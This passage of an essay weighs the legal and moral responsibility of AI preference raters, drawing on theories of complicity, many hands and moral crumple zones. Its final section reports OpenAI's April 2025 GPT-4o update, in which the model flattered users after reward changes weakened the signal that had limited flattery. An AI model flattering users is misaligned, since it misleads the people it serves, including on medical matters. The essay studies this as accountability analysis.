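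For other employees, the main risk is trade-secret law, which can apply even to someone who copies no files. Ohio's supreme court held in 2008 that a client list was still a trade secret when a former employee had memorised it. General skill is not protected, so an engineer may use what she learned about welding in ten years at a factory, but not her old employer's unpublished settings for a particular machine. A vendor can also be liable if it has reason to know it is receiving stolen secrets, which gives it an incentive to check what experts upload rather than rely on their judgment.

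No reported lawsuit appears to accuse a rater of revealing an employer's or client's secrets in a task. The nearest case concerns a vendor's own secrets. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, alleging that Ling took more than 100 confidential files, some about Scale's strategy for a major customer, and passed them to Mercor. Taking files to a competitor is much more deliberate than forgetting to remove a client's name from a prompt, but the case shows that a company in this business will sue an individual to protect its own information.

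An expert also depends on the vendor to protect whatever she gives it. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* on raters who were suing Mercor over its handling of their information. If a lawyer uploaded a former client's contract and it leaked in the same way, the client would have a complaint against both the vendor and the lawyer.

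## Whether raters are morally responsible

A rater may have done wrong even if nobody could successfully sue them. Philosophers writing about large organisations, complicity and learning machines have studied people in roughly a rater's position. They disagree about whether the rater who chose the warm reply shares the blame for what happened to the user.

### Why raters might share the blame

The annotator read both replies, saw that one praised a patient for stopping a drug, and picked it. She may not have known whose chatbot it was, but she probably knew that companies use such choices to train chatbots for the public. In other jobs, that much knowledge usually brings some responsibility. A nurse who gives a dose she can see is wrong is not excused because a doctor prescribed it, and neither is a bookkeeper who enters a false invoice on a manager's orders. Under the International Law Commission's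 1950 summary of the Nuremberg principles, superior orders are no excuse if the person had a real moral choice. Those crimes were far worse than a bad rating, but the people who committed them were often under far more pressure to obey.

Her small influence is a weaker excuse than it seems. In the earlier example with a thousand raters, one switched vote raised the share of cautious replies by 0.1 percentage points. If a million people asked that model about stopping an antidepressant, about a thousand more of them would read the warning. At the training setting that nearly erases minority opinion, about ten more would. Real training is messier, and other comparisons would dilute the effect or cancel it. Still, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered it a common mistake in moral arithmetic to ignore tiny effects on very many people. Her click may well have hurt somebody, even if it did not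 hurt this user.

Some people worried about AI safety have proposed appealing to raters directly. They would advertise on the sites that annotators use, linking to short guides about how raters' choices shape a model, and would present safe AI as a shared responsibility. In their example, a novelist asks how a virus could spread through air conditioning, and a rater must choose between a guarded answer and a detailed one. Neither answer is wrong, and the engineers may never have thought of the question. They concede that it would be hard to check whether raters behaved differently afterwards, and that some might see the campaign as ideological interference.

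They would have a point, because a rater who followed the guide against her instructions would put an outside group's standard into the data without the developer's knowledge, and a group with worse aims could buy the same advertisements. The campaign would be easier to defend if it encouraged raters to report dangerous instructions and skip questions they didn't know enough to judge, since other people could then see the problem and decide what to do.

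### Why they might not

The annotator could not predict how the reward model would generalise from her click, which weakens the case for blaming her. If a codename hid the project's purpose, she may have thought she was improving a chatbot's manners. She could not delay the release or add a warning, and she might have lost work she needed if she had refused the task. She can also say that she relied on others to do their part. If every annotator departed from the guidelines whenever she thought best, the developer would have little idea what it was teaching its model.

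These excuses are not equally good. Ignorance and pressure vary from person to person, so they can excuse an annotator without excusing her manager. Having little influence or no control over the release is an excuse available to almost everyone at a large company. In interviews with 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), many did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to address, or within their power to address. If engineers and annotators can both pass these questions on, there may be nobody left to address them.

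### Many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses examples such as oil spills and bank failures. He keeps the ordinary conditions for responsibility, which are causation, knowledge and control, but thinks organisations excuse people too easily when applying them.

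He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it also excuses her replacement, and the next replacement, until nobody is responsible. An annotator therefore cannot defend a rating she knew was bad by saying that the vendor had thousands of others who would have given the same rating.

Her better defense is that her click hardly mattered. For such cases, Thompson advises describing the outcome more exactly. Few individuals can be said to have caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but it is easier to identify who skipped a safety precaution on the well. Likewise, the annotator did not put the user in hospital in any sense that would justify blaming her for it, but she alone created the particular record that ranked praise above a warning. Whether she deserves blame for that record depends on what she knew and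 how free she was.

Thompson discusses freedom using Aristotle's example of a sea captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm. The captain chose to do this, but a fair judge would consider his alternatives. An annotator who says "I had no choice" usually means that her alternatives were bad. That reduces her blame, and reduces it more if she would have lost her rent money than if she would have lost a bonus.

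Thompson accepts that even when everyone has received a fair share of blame, the shares together may add up to less than the harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people in advance to find and correct faults in how they work, so that it is clear whom to blame if those people fail. A developer could give one named person the duty of approving rater instructions and the power to stop a batch. Someone inside the company may be afraid to use that power, while an outsider may not know enough to use it well, and Thompson admits this tension. Raters could ease it, because an independent overseer who heard from them privately would quickly learn which instructions were causing trouble.

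Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She identified three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), she and three co-authors extend the argument to machine learning. They describe a pipeline in which designers, engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists pass work from one group to the next. Their list omits annotators, who plainly contribute to the pipeline too.

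The four writers distinguish being to blame from having to answer for what happened. Corporate officers who did nothing wrong can still owe the public an explanation, because they have the authority to explain what happened or the money to put it right. A manager might therefore have to answer for an annotator's rating even if only the annotator was careless.

Cooper and colleagues grant that some error is inherent in machine learning, and a developer could object that demanding an explanation for each mistake is therefore pointless. But someone decided how much error to accept and can explain that decision. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it does much worse in use, the developers may call this a bug when the real cause was carelessness. A developer that dismisses a reply about antidepressants as "the model getting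 it wrong" could be doing the same, especially if its own instructions rewarded encouragement.

### Taking part in a wrong and helping with one

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to judge responsibility by how much difference each person made. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, who examines the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 bombers, and the same number of people would have died if only 999 bombers had flown. Each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz still holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

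In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter from a book first published in 2000, Kutz (2010) treats this kind of intention as enough to make someone accountable, but thinks moral philosophers should also ask what each person owes and to whom. Levine would not accuse an individual airman of homicide, but he does think that an airman who said "I had no effect on the numbers killed, so I don't care what happened" would be morally defective. Unlike someone who spent the war at home in Iowa, the airman owes regret and some honest thought about his part.

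Critics reply that this gives up the reason for holding people to account, which is that their actions help explain what happened. Kutz could answer that the raid happened because thousands of people were willing to take part, so each man's willingness is part of the explanation even if his bombs made no difference to the result.

The airmen knew they were bombing a city, but it is harder to say what an annotator has joined. She joined a project to make a chatbot more helpful, and the bad advice was a failure of that project rather than its aim. On a strict reading of Kutz's principle, she did not intentionally take part in any wrong. Lawson (2013) would widen the principle to cover people who *knowingly* take part in a collective harm. This would still exclude most annotators, though it would include anyone who could see what the project was doing.

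Pauer-Studer offers an alternative account in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. She argues that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This fits annotators well, because their role can consist almost entirely of applying a client's rules. If those rules are bad, an annotator cannot easily separate her work from them, even if she dislikes them.

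Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, distinguish differently between committing a wrong and being complicit in it. For them, people who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. A merely complicit person makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be causal or at least potentially causal, so an annotator could be complicit even if the developer later discarded her batch.

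In the notation of *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, their formula for how much blame a complicit act deserves is:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- **CB** is the blame that the complicit person deserves, before any justification such as choosing the lesser evil.
- **RF**, the responsibility factor, depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew she was contributing, and whether she knew that what she was contributing to was wrong.
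- **BF** is how bad the other person's wrong was.
- **CF** is the size of her contribution. It takes in how essential the contribution was, how close to the harm, whether she could have reversed it, and whether she helped with the planning.
- **SP** is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A rater meets both knowledge requirements if she could and should have known. If she could not have known, or did not act voluntarily, both RF and her blame are zero.

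Suppose a client pays annotators to make a companion chatbot cruel. We can apply the formula to them with invented numbers, scoring responsibility (RF) and contribution (CF) from 0 to 1, and badness (BF) and shared purpose (SP) from 0 to 10. The project's badness is 8, and each annotator's contribution is 0.001. One annotator complies reluctantly because she needs the money, so her responsibility is 0.5 and her shared purpose is 0. Her blame is (0.5 × 8 × 0.001) + 0, or 0.004. Another makes the same clicks freely and likes the idea of a cruel chatbot, so her responsibility is 1 and her shared purpose is 6. Her blame is (1 × 8 × 0.001) + 6, or 6.008.

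Almost all the difference comes from purpose, because the second half of the formula does not include contribution. When thousands of people each contribute a little, their responsibility under the formula therefore depends mainly on what they wanted. That seems right for the enthusiast but too lenient for the reluctant annotator, particularly if she made thousands of such choices over several months.

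The formula also has trouble with honest mistakes, since nobody can be complicit unless somebody else has done wrong. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still gave dangerous advice, the badness factor is arguably zero, and even an annotator who guessed what would happen is nearly blameless. Lepora and Goodin can reply that a wrong need not be malicious. It could be wrong in itself to release a chatbot that answers medical questions after letting untrained people judge its answers, and an annotator who realised this could be complicit.

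The person who does the worse thing is usually more to blame, but pressure can also reverse this. In an example from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Sam makes Jim kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. A manager who threatens to remove annotators unless they approve something harmful is in Sam's position. But losing work is a much weaker threat than losing a wife, so duress excuses the annotators less than it excuses Jim.

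### Responsibility for what happens next

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, thought blame was often the wrong response to harm from a system that millions of people kept going by following its normal rules. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses clothing as its main example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought garments from the Philippines through an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter. The exporter hired a contractor that used many smaller factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. The chain from developer to vendor to rater is shorter, but it separates the developer from the rater in the same way.

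Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, only people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm are responsible for it. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. She later wrote that how much each person should do depends partly on their power, how much they benefit, and their ability to act with others.

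Raters fit this model because they both suffer from the system's pay and secrecy and help produce its results. An annotator might meet the responsibility Young describes by joining others to press for a right to skip medical tasks or a way to question instructions. The developer should do far more, since it has more power and profits more. A vendor that stops raters from talking to one another, as Mercor did on Nova, takes away their main way of doing their share.

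*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model can lead people to play down guilt, such as Americans' collective guilt for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. An AI executive could similarly play down their own guilt by saying that executives, raters and users all share responsibility for safe AI. Young's reply is that she never meant her model to replace liability. Thugs who beat factory workers and the managers who hire them are guilty of crimes, but their guilt does not clear the companies that buy the clothes. Likewise, an executive can share a duty to improve the industry and also be to blame for a particular release. *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* (Buddeberg 2026) attempts to apply Young's work to AI.

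### A gap, or too many people to ask

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. Normally, he argues, a manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator through the manual. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine does what the manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that learns can do something neither of them could have predicted. He imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer installed a sound program, but it has since changed itself to suit the building's traffic.

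Matthias's account of why this happens applies almost exactly to preference data. Unlike the builder of an expert system, the trainer of a neural network can teach a rule without being able to state it. An annotator who prefers A to B may likewise be unable to say why.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible, not that there is a responsibility gap. He separates being to blame from being answerable, which means owing an explanation. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an explanation of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have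 prevented it.

Matthias could reply that an explanation without blame leaves part of the gap open, since the injured person may also want to know who did wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, and filling one need not fill the others. On Kiener's test, an annotator told only to pick the more helpful reply is probably not answerable to the user, because guarding against medical harm was never part of her job. A pharmacist hired to catch dangerous advice had that obligation, so she would owe an explanation if her ratings contributed to the harm.

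The gap is also narrower for chatbots than for Matthias's lift, which went on learning after it left the factory. A developer usually trains a chatbot before release, tests it, runs it on its own computers and can withdraw it within days. Although the developer may be unable to predict a particular sentence, it can predict that some people will ask about their medicines.

### Where the blame lands

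The greater practical danger for a junior worker may be that she takes the blame, rather than that nobody does. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such workers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the clogged filter that started the accident. Elish agrees that the operators made serious mistakes but objects to an account that considers only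 those mistakes.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, but prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company.

Raters need this protection because people blame them even when they are far from the harm. Some people, for example, attribute chatbots' overuse of "delve" to raters' dialects, though this theory is unproven. Inside a company, removing a rater is also easier than admitting that a manager wrote bad instructions. Companies can also deliberately shift blame onto raters, which is the responsibility laundering that Coyne describes.

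Experiments on self-driving cars give a rough idea of how the public divides blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a computer controlled together. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the computer. When both made mistakes, people blamed the computer less and the human more. This fits Elish's worry, but people might judge a rater more gently than a driver because a rater can't step in at the last second to brake.

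Some raters feel responsible. In 2025 a worker on Mechanical Turk told *The Guardian* that she had nearly labelled a tweet as harmless because she did not recognise a racial slur in it, and then wondered how often she had made the same mistake without noticing. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers also believed those choices could affect the model, but hoped to damage it. Two people can't show how raters in general feel, but these two show that a sense of influence can make one person more careful and another destructive.

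### Four raters

The theories are easier to compare when they all have to judge the same people. Imagine four annotators:

- **Ana** gets the medication task with a guideline that says to reward encouragement. She knows nothing about antidepressants, reads both replies carefully and picks the warm one.
- **Ben** gets the same task and clicks at random to finish sooner.
- **Carla** works on a companion chatbot. Her instructions tell her to prefer replies that belittle users who try to end the conversation. She can see that this is cruel, but she does it.
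- **Dev** gets Ana's task and tells his manager that clinicians should judge it. The manager tells him to follow the guideline, and he does.

The verdicts below extend each theory from the cases its author had in mind.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Excused if her ignorance was not her fault | To blame for false records, however little they changed | To blame, though pressure may reduce it | Partly excused; the manager is more to blame |
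| Joint project | Took part in a project that went wrong, so some regret is fitting | Pretended to take part | Took part in the wrong itself | Took part, but has a better account to give |
| Complicity | Not to blame if she could not have known | Some blame if he could have known that carelessness might hurt users | To blame even if she did not share the purpose | Some blame, because he knew |
| Social connection | Should help to improve the guideline | Should help too, but can also be at fault | Should help to end the practice, and can also be at fault | Has begun to do his share and should look for allies |
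| Responsibility gap | Possibly nobody is to blame | At fault for his clicks, though perhaps nobody is for the reply | No gap, because the client wanted this behaviour | Hardly any gap, because the manager had a warning |
| Crumple zone | At risk of taking blame for the guideline | An easy scapegoat for the whole project | At fault, but should not shield the client | Safer if he kept a copy of his message |

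Everyone on this list would hold Carla at least partly responsible. She knew what she was rewarding, and the project's purpose was itself wrong, so the usual difficulty of connecting a rating to an accident hardly arises. Her position would change if the client had told her that the cruel replies would train a filter to catch cruelty, because she would then be taking part in a different project, even if her clicks were identical. An annotator who is told, without explanation, to reward cruel replies should therefore ask what the data is for before assuming the purpose is good.

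Ben's random clicks are less harmful to users than they look. They favour the warning about as often as the praise, so they mostly add noise to the data instead of biasing it. He has certainly cheated the vendor. His responsibility to users depends on whether he could foresee that careless answers about medicines might reach them, and the task made that fairly obvious.

The theories disagree most about Ana and Dev. They made the same click under the same guideline, but Lepora and Goodin's formula gives Dev more blame because he knew the guideline was dangerous and she did not. A rater who never asks questions would then be less to blame than one who raises an alarm and stays. That seems backwards, since only Dev did anything to protect the user.

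The formula gives this result because it covers only the click. Dev also objected, and he deserves credit for that even though he clicked. After his warning, the manager could no longer plead ignorance. Thompson's approach handles this better because it takes into account who in the organisation had knowledge and power. Dev had the knowledge but little power to act on it, and once he had spoken, the manager had both.

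What Dev did next still matters. If the worst likely result was a slightly preachy chatbot, carrying on after one objection was reasonable. If he expected the model to tell people to suddenly stop taking their medicines, he should at least have skipped the pair, or recorded a preference for the warning and risked failing a check. How much risk he can fairly be expected to take depends on his other income and whether the vendor punishes people who skip.

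Ana is not automatically innocent either. Whether she "could and should have known" depends partly on whether she ought to have spent time finding out. Looking up the drug might have taken two minutes, and if she had that time, she bears a little blame. If she was being timed and the vendor penalised slow work, most of that blame belongs to whoever set the timer.

### The flattering update of April 2025

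OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented real case, although the people involved differed somewhat from those in the examples. The testers who had doubts were experienced model designers on OpenAI's staff, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ordinary users.

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together the changes, including the new signal from users' clicks, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

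Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. A few staff testers sensed that something was off, but they did not explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and flattery was against its Model Spec. The company had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease, and it chose to rely on the results.

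By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that "We fell short" and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a longer account, OpenAI also admitted its mistake and promised to let problems of behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reached much the same diagnosis and thought the biggest mistake was following automated tests and user trials over the testers.

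The testers were in a position like Dev's, but their complaint was vaguer. It is hard to blame them for that, because their job was to notice what the tests had missed, and experienced people often sense a fault before they can name it. A manager who hears that several experts find a model slightly off can ask them to spend another day finding out why.

The users who clicked thumbs-up have an even better excuse. Most of them probably meant only that they liked an answer, and it would be a stretch to say they joined a project to train a flattering model. Kutz's principle applies only to people who intend to take part, and someone who taps an icon at the end of a chat may not know the project exists.

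The case doesn't leave much of a responsibility gap either. OpenAI may not have been able to predict how the changes would combine, but it chose to combine them, had some warning, and could reverse the release within days. It also accepted responsibility itself, so neither the testers nor the users became a crumple zone.

Thompson would probably still find OpenAI's account incomplete. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for explaining at length what went wrong while declining to judge the individuals who made the key decisions. OpenAI does something similar on a much smaller scale. It writes "we" throughout, names nobody who approved the launch, and does not say who will have to answer if the new checks fail.

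OpenAI does not mention paid raters in its account, so it does not say whether their judgments helped build the primary reward signal. If they did, the raters' work may have helped limit the flattery until the company gave that signal less weight.
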